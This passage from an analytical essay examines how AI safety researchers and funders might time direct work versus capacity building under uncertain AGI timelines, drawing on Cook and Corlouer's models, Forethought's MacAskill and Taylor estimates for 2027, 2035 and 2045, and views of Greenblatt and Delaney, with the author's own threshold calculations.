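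She also needs to keep enough in reserve to grow. In *Do confident short timelines make sense*, Tsvi thinks people working to reduce existential risk strongly overemphasise plans that help only if AGI comes in less than ten years. If he is right, and those people give substantial weight to a later peak, they may be neglecting the training and institutions that would let them rebuild after the early peak has passed.

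### The cost of holding the wrong view

The planner might prefer to find out which peak is correct. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder would gain by correcting her timelines. He used both models from his work with Corlouer, one about spending money and the other about using up a community's capacity.

The funder is unsure which of two views about when AGI will arrive is correct. The short view has a median of 2027, with the middle half of its probability between 2025 and 2030. The medium view, taken from the Metaculus community, has a median of 2039, with the middle half between 2030 and 2060. A funder who gives them equal weight has a median of 2030. Cook found the best schedule for each view, then calculated how well it would do if the other view were correct. Each score in the table is the chance that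 AGI goes well, discounted for other catastrophes, when safety is of medium difficulty.

| Model | Correct view | Score with the schedule for the other view | Score with the right schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

Cook's summary seems to have swapped two of these results. It gives a 40% gain for a funder who moves from the medium view to the short one and a 20% gain for a funder who moves the other way. In the detailed results, the larger gain comes from moving from the short view to the medium one. This matches Cook's discussion, where he writes that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain.

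Cook found the largest gains when safety is hard and the funder is mistakenly confident in short timelines. Such a funder spends heavily at the start and has little left when AGI comes in the 2040s. A funder who wrongly believes the medium view has at least done some work by the time AGI comes in 2027, and has lost only the chance to do more. The gains were smallest when safety is easy, probably because almost any schedule then does fairly well.

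Cook found little or no gain from recalculating the schedule when the funder's confidence in the short view changed by less than ten percentage points. Even when it rose from 40% to 60%, the gain was very small.

The two-peak example suggests that the loss from a poor schedule grows roughly with the square of the error. With short-lived work and γ = 1, the planner divides her resources in proportion to the probabilities. If she gives the early peak 40% when she should give it 50%, the loss is equivalent to throwing away 2% of her resources. If she gives it 10% when she should give it 90%, the loss is equivalent to throwing away 83% (own calculation). Near the best schedule, moving a little money from one period to another loses almost nothing, because the last dollar is worth about the same in both.

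Constant returns make the best schedule, but not the outcome, far more sensitive to the probability placed on the early peak. A planner who raises that probability from 66% to 69% should switch from waiting two decades to acting at once. If she keeps waiting, she loses only about 6% of the value, because the two plans are nearly equal in value at that point (own calculation).

Cook's percentages depend on the same guessed inputs as the original models. He expected smaller gains from the simple spending rules he had tested with uncertain inputs. His mixture also has only one peak. Lognormals fitted to the quartiles of his two views have modes only a year or two apart, so an equal mixture peaks once, in about 2025 (own calculation). The study therefore measures the loss from confusing two broad views. That loss could be larger for a belief with a real gap between two peaks, because the two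 schedules would have less in common.

### How much better forecasts are worth

The gains in Cook's table go to a funder who was nearly certain and turned out to be wrong. She can't expect such a gain in advance, because she thinks she is probably right. If she gives the short view a 95% chance, finding out which view is correct would raise her expected score in the money model by at most about 1%. At equal odds, the increase would be at most 10% (own calculation). These are upper limits because they assume that without the information she must follow one of the two extreme schedules, when a compromise might do better.

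The people who would benefit most from better forecasts may be the least willing to fund them. A funder who is 95% sure of short timelines will see little reason to investigate further. A colleague who suspects she is overconfident has good reason to ask her to investigate anyway, particularly if she is about to give up training and recruitment to put everything into immediate work. Cook also thinks that forecasting could help most those who are already convinced of short timelines, and that people benefit more from it if their beliefs would change easily.

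Most forecasting work changes estimates only slightly, and small changes are of very little use for scheduling. But 80,000 Hours warns that the probabilities in its three scenarios could easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. In the two-peak example, an error of that size from a starting point of 40% does as much harm as losing 12–14% of the planner's resources (own calculation). It could therefore be worthwhile for her to work toward a stable estimate, but not to argue over whether the figure is 40% or 45%.

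The most valuable evidence would help show whether AI will arrive in the early peak or the later one, before the early peak has passed. Examples include whether AI research tools speed up progress enough to offset scarcer chips, and whether more training can fix the remaining weaknesses of AI systems or a new approach is required. A forecast of the exact year within the early peak would be less useful, since a planner who expects AI within five years should do direct work now whichever year it arrives.

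Forecasting also takes time that a researcher could spend on other work. Cook compared these two uses of time in a rough model in which she deliberates for a while and then works more effectively until AGI arrives. Deliberation helps her more if she learns she has longer than she thought, because she then benefits from the better plan for more years. Cook called the model highly flawed, and it assumes she can't do any safety work while deliberating.

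Sometimes the same next step is best under both views, so a funder doesn't need to decide between them. In 2022, Cook believed the AI safety community was spending less than it should even under the medium view, so he supported extra spending whatever a funder's timelines were. He also pointed out that much of the work that helps if AI arrives early builds skills that would be useful later.

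## Weighting each arrival date by how much work could change

Two people can agree on the probability of every arrival date and still be right to follow different schedules. One might be able to do a lot if AI arrives in 2028 and very little if it arrives in 2040, while the reverse is true for the other. They differ in *leverage*, which is how much good a unit of work does if AI arrives on a given date. A schedule should weight each date by its probability multiplied by its leverage.

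One reason leverage varies with arrival date is Cotton-Barratt's point that the problem would be more neglected if AI arrived early. Daniel Kokotajlo asked for other reasons in November 2020, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* His timelines had been getting shorter, and he thought there were probably general reasons, apart from probability, to favour plans for either short or long timelines, but he and his colleagues were very unsure which mattered most. One answer was that neglect is probably worst at both extremes, because a very late arrival would follow a slump in AI during which people lost interest in safety.

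### A threshold for two dates

Suppose AI will arrive either early, with probability p, or late. A planner can do direct work now or build capacity. If AI comes late, the capacity will produce k times as much work as she could do today. If it comes early, the capacity will produce nothing. Direct work done now helps in both cases, and its value is 1 if AI comes late and m if it comes early. The expected value of direct work is pm + (1 − p), and the expected value of building is (1 − p)k. Direct work is therefore better when

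p/(1 − p) > (k − 1)/m.

If k = 1.5 and work is worth the same in both cases, she should do direct work when the chance of early arrival is above 33%. The threshold falls to 20% if work is worth twice as much in the early case, and rises to 43% if it is worth 0.65 times as much (own calculation).

Growth of about 8% a year for five years gives k = 1.5, so "early" can mean the next five years. Ord puts the chance of arrival in that period at 20%, which favours building capacity if m = 1 and is exactly at the threshold if m = 2. Kokotajlo's March distribution puts it at about 50%, which is enough to favour direct work in all three cases.

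The hazard rule can include leverage too (own calculation). Let L(t) be the leverage of work if AI arrives at time t, and let A(t) be the average leverage over all arrival dates after t, weighted by their probabilities. Lasting work done at time t has an expected value of S(t) × A(t) per unit. Repeating the earlier derivation with this value in place of S(t) shows that the planner should switch to direct work when

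h(t) × L(t)/A(t)

passes the growth rate g. In other words, she multiplies the hazard by the leverage of work if AI arrives now, compared with its average leverage if AI arrives later.

At 10% growth, this weighting reverses the advice for Kokotajlo's March hazard of 12% if near-term leverage is less than about 83% of the later average. It reverses the advice for Ord's hazard of 4.5% if near-term leverage is more than about 2.2 times the later average. Differences of this size are plausible but hard to measure.

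### Why more risk can mean more leverage or less

Many people who work on AI safety think that early arrival would be more dangerous because there would be less time to prepare, but that alone doesn't determine the arrival date for which extra work would make more difference. On Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped success curve, an extra unit of preparedness raises Q, the chance that AI goes well, by an amount proportional to Q(1 − Q), so it helps most when Q is 50%.

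The table shows two planners who both think early arrival is riskier. It assumes that the curve is equally steep at both dates and again takes k = 1.5 (own calculation).

| Planner | Chance AI goes well if early | Chance AI goes well if late | Early leverage compared with late | Do direct work if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 95% | 4.4 times | 10% |
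| Pessimist | 1% | 20% | 0.06 times | 89% |

If the optimist and the pessimist both give early arrival a 50% chance and agree about which date is more dangerous, they should still choose different work. The optimist should do direct work because she thinks late arrival will probably go well without her. The pessimist, who thinks early arrival is almost hopeless, should build capacity.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, calls the optimist's reasoning "firefighting". If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk may come from AI arriving unusually early, so someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe should focus on those scenarios. He calls the pessimist's reasoning "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games for playing as though the cards you need to win will turn up. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might expect the world to survive mostly in scenarios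 where AI arrives late, and so focus on those.

The same model also weakens the argument from neglect. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in a funder's budget would add the same amount to the chance of success. But when Cook and Corlouer varied the starting budget, raising it from a hundredth of the community's actual money to a tenth added 0.05 to the discounted chance of success, the next tenfold increase added 0.23, and the one after that added 0.35. An extra dollar still buys less in a richer field, but the drop is smaller than logarithmic returns imply, so extra work loses less of its effect if AI arrives late.

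### Betting against one's own forecast

Cook and Corlouer call a schedule a "wager" if it bets on dates the funder considers unlikely, because she can achieve more if AI arrives then. They found two kinds of wager.

The funder mentioned in the discussion of the right tail, who has a 2030 median but saves for later decades, is betting on late arrival. She starts with a 0.1% chance of success, so far down the curve that early spending is nearly useless. Seven more units of preparedness would raise her chance to only 0.2%, whereas near the middle of the curve they would raise it from 41% to 59% (own calculation). She therefore saves until she can afford to reach the middle, and accepts that AI will probably arrive first.

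The funder needs about 69 units to reach the middle of her curve, slightly more than the 64 in the ordinary hard case, where the chance of success starts at 4%. But her curve is twice as steep, so much more of the gain comes near the end (own calculation). Difficulty alone doesn't justify the wager. Cook and Corlouer describe a "sweet spot" in which the steep part of the curve is out of reach now but within reach in the next few decades. If nothing she does this century could get her off the flat part, she should spend at a steadier rate.

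A low discount rate is also necessary. At the 0.5% a year used for this case, success in 2050 is worth 87% as much as success in 2022, compared with 57% at the model's standard 2% (own calculation). The funder must also be able to manage without much influence over AI companies, or to buy it later at a reasonable price. With the standard inputs, a dollar eventually buys only a thirtieth of the influence it bought in 2022, so there is little reason to save money for influence. Research lasts much longer, and the wager's inputs make it a good substitute for influence.

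The wager on early arrival reverses the last condition. Here the funder has a median AGI arrival date of 2050 and a 10% chance of success at the start, but research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should spend heavily now, even though their 2050 curve gives only about a 14% chance of AGI in the first ten years (own calculation).

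They don't explain this result step by step, but the success curve suggests a reason. When research and influence are poor substitutes, the scarcer one limits preparedness, and their funder starts with much less influence than research. While influence is cheap, spending on it moves her quickly towards the steep part of the curve. Decades later, she may have too little influence to leave the flat part, however much money she has saved. Early arrival is unlikely, but it is the case in which her spending can improve the chance of success.

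Very high discount rates lead to the same schedule, but only because the funder then cares little about late dates. Cook and Corlouer wanted more research on the early wager because it can only be made now. Whether it is a good bet depends mostly on how fast influence becomes scarce, and their figures for that are guesses.

### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

These calculations assume that success is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. In a January 2026 Forethought research note, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor drop that assumption. They define arrival as the full automation of AI research and development, and compare three possible arrival dates.

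If it happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to do it, in a world much like the present one. Better software would drive rapid progress, and no binding international agreements would cover transformative AI. By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China would have a substantial chance. A government project or a newer company might have replaced today's leaders, and people would have had a decade to get used to AI. By the end of 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower, and people might have a long time to use human-level AI to help with safety.

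MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways to do good. One is to reduce the risk of AI takeover, and the other is to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups carried out with AI. They measure the value of the future from 0, for takeover, to 1, for the best achievable outcome. The benefits are then

reducing takeover risk: fall in the chance of takeover × value of the future without takeover

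improving the future: rise in the value of the future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover.

Preventing AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then controls the future, so a planner who works on preventing it also needs to know how well the world would handle everything else.

To compare the dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. Each cell below gives Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's. All the figures assume no AI takeover, and each row also assumes that the world has passed the tests in the rows above it.

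| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control of almost all resources | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe does lasting damage | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
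| Value of the future without takeover | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

For the first row, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world in 2027, and the United States 85%. She thinks a Chinese victory would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time, and an American one about 22% of the time, through a coup. Together these give a risk of about 24%. By 2035, she expects a slower transition and better preparation to cut the American coup risk to 10%, but China's chance of a decisive advantage to rise to 30%, so the total risk changes little.

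On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as it is if automation comes in 2027, and 1.93 times as much as if it comes in 2045. On MacAskill's figures, the ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. Taylor's four numbers for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would reduce her 1.93 to about 1.75 (own calculation). MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about every date, but this doesn't affect the comparison because it depends only on ratios.

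The middle date comes out best because it avoids some of the problems at each end. A slower transition gives institutions more warning and more AI labour to help them respond. The extra years also bring progress in fields such as philosophy and institutional design. But a longer wait makes it more likely that an authoritarian government will lead, and prolongs the period in which engineered pandemics or a great-power war might do lasting damage.

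MacAskill and Taylor warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look best under the shortest timelines. They initially expected longer timelines to be better and had not fully appreciated how much China's growing chance of leading would matter.

Their table supports the warning. They name extreme concentration of power as the main problem with early arrival, but the row for it raises the value of 2035 relative to 2027 by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. Most of the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, although fear of less extreme concentration also affects the values row. If those two rows had the same figures for 2027 as for 2035, the ratio of 2035's value to 2027's would fall from 1.29 to 1.04 for Taylor and from 1.54 to 1.06 for MacAskill. Taylor calls her 2027 figures in those rows "illegible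 guesses", and raising each by eight percentage points would put 2027 slightly ahead (own calculation).

### Different advice for researchers and funders

For people who work on takeover, leverage has two parts: the value of the future and how much they can reduce the risk, which depends on what they can contribute.

In the 2027 scenario, a researcher who already knows the field would be one of few people able to help. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that she could reduce the risk enough to outweigh the lower value of the future. A funder can do more if AI arrives later, because she could help new organisations grow first. A slower transition might also let her pay for AI workers. Once an AI system can do a job, she could run as many copies as she could afford, without recruiting or training them.

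The two-date threshold shows how much the best choices for the researcher and the funder can differ for this reason. Let early arrival mean 2027 and late arrival mean 2035. Suppose the researcher can reduce takeover risk twice as much in the early case as in the late one, and the funder can reduce it half as much in the early case as in the late one. With k = 1.5 and the two estimates of 1.29 and 1.54, the researcher should do direct work if the chance of early arrival is above 24–28%, while the funder should spend now only if it is above 56–61% (own calculation). If both put the chance at 40%, the researcher should do direct work and the funder should not spend yet, even though they share the same cause and the same beliefs about AI.

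For people who want to reduce takeover risk, MacAskill and Taylor recommend focusing on AI arriving in 2 to 10 years, with direct workers at the near end of that range and funders at the far end. For people who want to improve futures in which no takeover happens, they tentatively recommend focusing on AI arriving more than 10 years from now, mainly because the world is more likely to avoid takeover if AI comes late, so an improvement is more likely to matter. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% with early arrival and 80% with late arrival, the same improvement is worth a third more with late arrival (own calculation).

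They are less sure whether people will be able to make equally large improvements later. Another decade of study might reveal much better opportunities, since analysts have only examined dangers such as AI-enabled coups in depth in the last few years. But many people in AI safety now work at or with leading AI companies, and would probably have less access to a government project or a Chinese one. Cook and Corlouer's wager on early arrival is based on the same concern about fading influence.

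There is also an argument that early arrival would be safer. Developers first train today's systems on human writing, which gives the systems detailed knowledge of human values. A later method might lack this advantage, for instance if developers trained AI from scratch to win strategy games. MacAskill and Taylor consider this the best argument against their view that takeover risk falls with time, but they still think later arrival is quite likely to be safer.

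Some of the note's advice has become dated since it came out in January. In mid-November 2026, the end of 2027 is less than fourteen months away, so researchers have under 60% of the time they had in January. Those who were ready to start then may still have high leverage in that scenario, but someone who still has to change careers probably does not.

### Work that carries over from one date to another

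Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Ord's *Broad Timelines* that he agreed with much of it but thought most people, or at least those who supply most of the skilled work, should focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance of coming within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

Greenblatt has three reasons besides neglect to expect more leverage under short timelines. First, less will have changed, so people can fit their plans to the actual situation. Second, people can think more concretely about events that are close. Third, he thinks early arrival is riskier and that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, though he notes that this depends on his views about risk. The third reason holds on the S-shaped curve for someone like the optimist in the earlier table, but not for someone who thinks early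 arrival is nearly hopeless.

His other argument is that work aimed at early arrival should still be quite useful if AI comes late, and should usually do little harm. In his experience, work aimed at late arrival transfers less well to early arrival.

The two-date example assumed that direct work keeps all its value in the late case. If it keeps only a share c, direct work is better when p/(1 − p) > (k − c)/m. At the rates of loss that Cook and Corlouer guessed for research on current language models, 23–68% of that research would still be useful after nine years. The table shows how likely early arrival must be for direct work to be better, assuming k = 1.5 and a nine-year gap between the two dates (own calculation).

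| Share of direct work still useful in the late case | m = 0.65 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| 68% | 56% | 45% | 29% |
| 23% | 66% | 56% | 39% |

With m = 1, losing about three-quarters of the work's value raises the threshold from 33% to 56%. If the work kept all its value, m would have to fall to about 0.4 to raise the threshold as much (own calculation). Someone who shares Greenblatt's 50% estimate for arrival within five years would do direct work in every case in the first row, but in the last row only if early leverage is high.

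Direct work on today's models may also train people who later move on to other problems, as Forethought expects, and c can then be greater than 1. If c reaches k, direct work is at least as good as building, however unlikely early arrival is. Greenblatt's case is therefore strongest for projects that train newcomers, and weaker for an experienced researcher who works alone on a technique that will soon be out of date.

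One reader doubted that work based on short timelines does so little harm. AI companies have used the expectation of early arrival to justify building advanced systems themselves, arguing that a careful developer should be at the front. If such work brings arrival closer, c could even be negative. This is a serious objection to some projects, but it applies little to a plan for monitoring models that already exist.

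Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of work should go into improving futures in which takeover doesn't happen, and that this work has more leverage under long timelines. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain. His disagreement with MacAskill and Taylor is narrower than it first appears, since they also favour fairly early dates for direct work on preventing takeover.

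Delaney takes a position between Ord's and Greenblatt's. He accepts broad timelines, thinks the reasons to act on shorter ones are a bit stronger, and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's distribution. One of his reasons, similar to Greenblatt's, is that people can switch from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones more easily than the reverse, though he makes an exception for slow work such as community building. The 30th percentile falls in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March distribution and around early 2033 on Ord's (own calculation).

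Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and, in theory, would weigh the effects of work at every date. If the 30th percentile divides probability times leverage into two equal halves, the suggestion also implies that work before that date has about 2.3 times as much leverage, on average, as work after it. If Forethought's ratios for 2027 and 2035 applied to the two periods, a researcher would need to be able to reduce takeover risk 3 to 3.6 times as much in the earlier period as in the later one (own calculation). Some staff at leading AI companies may be in that position. Delaney thinks they should concentrate on very short timelines and school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast.
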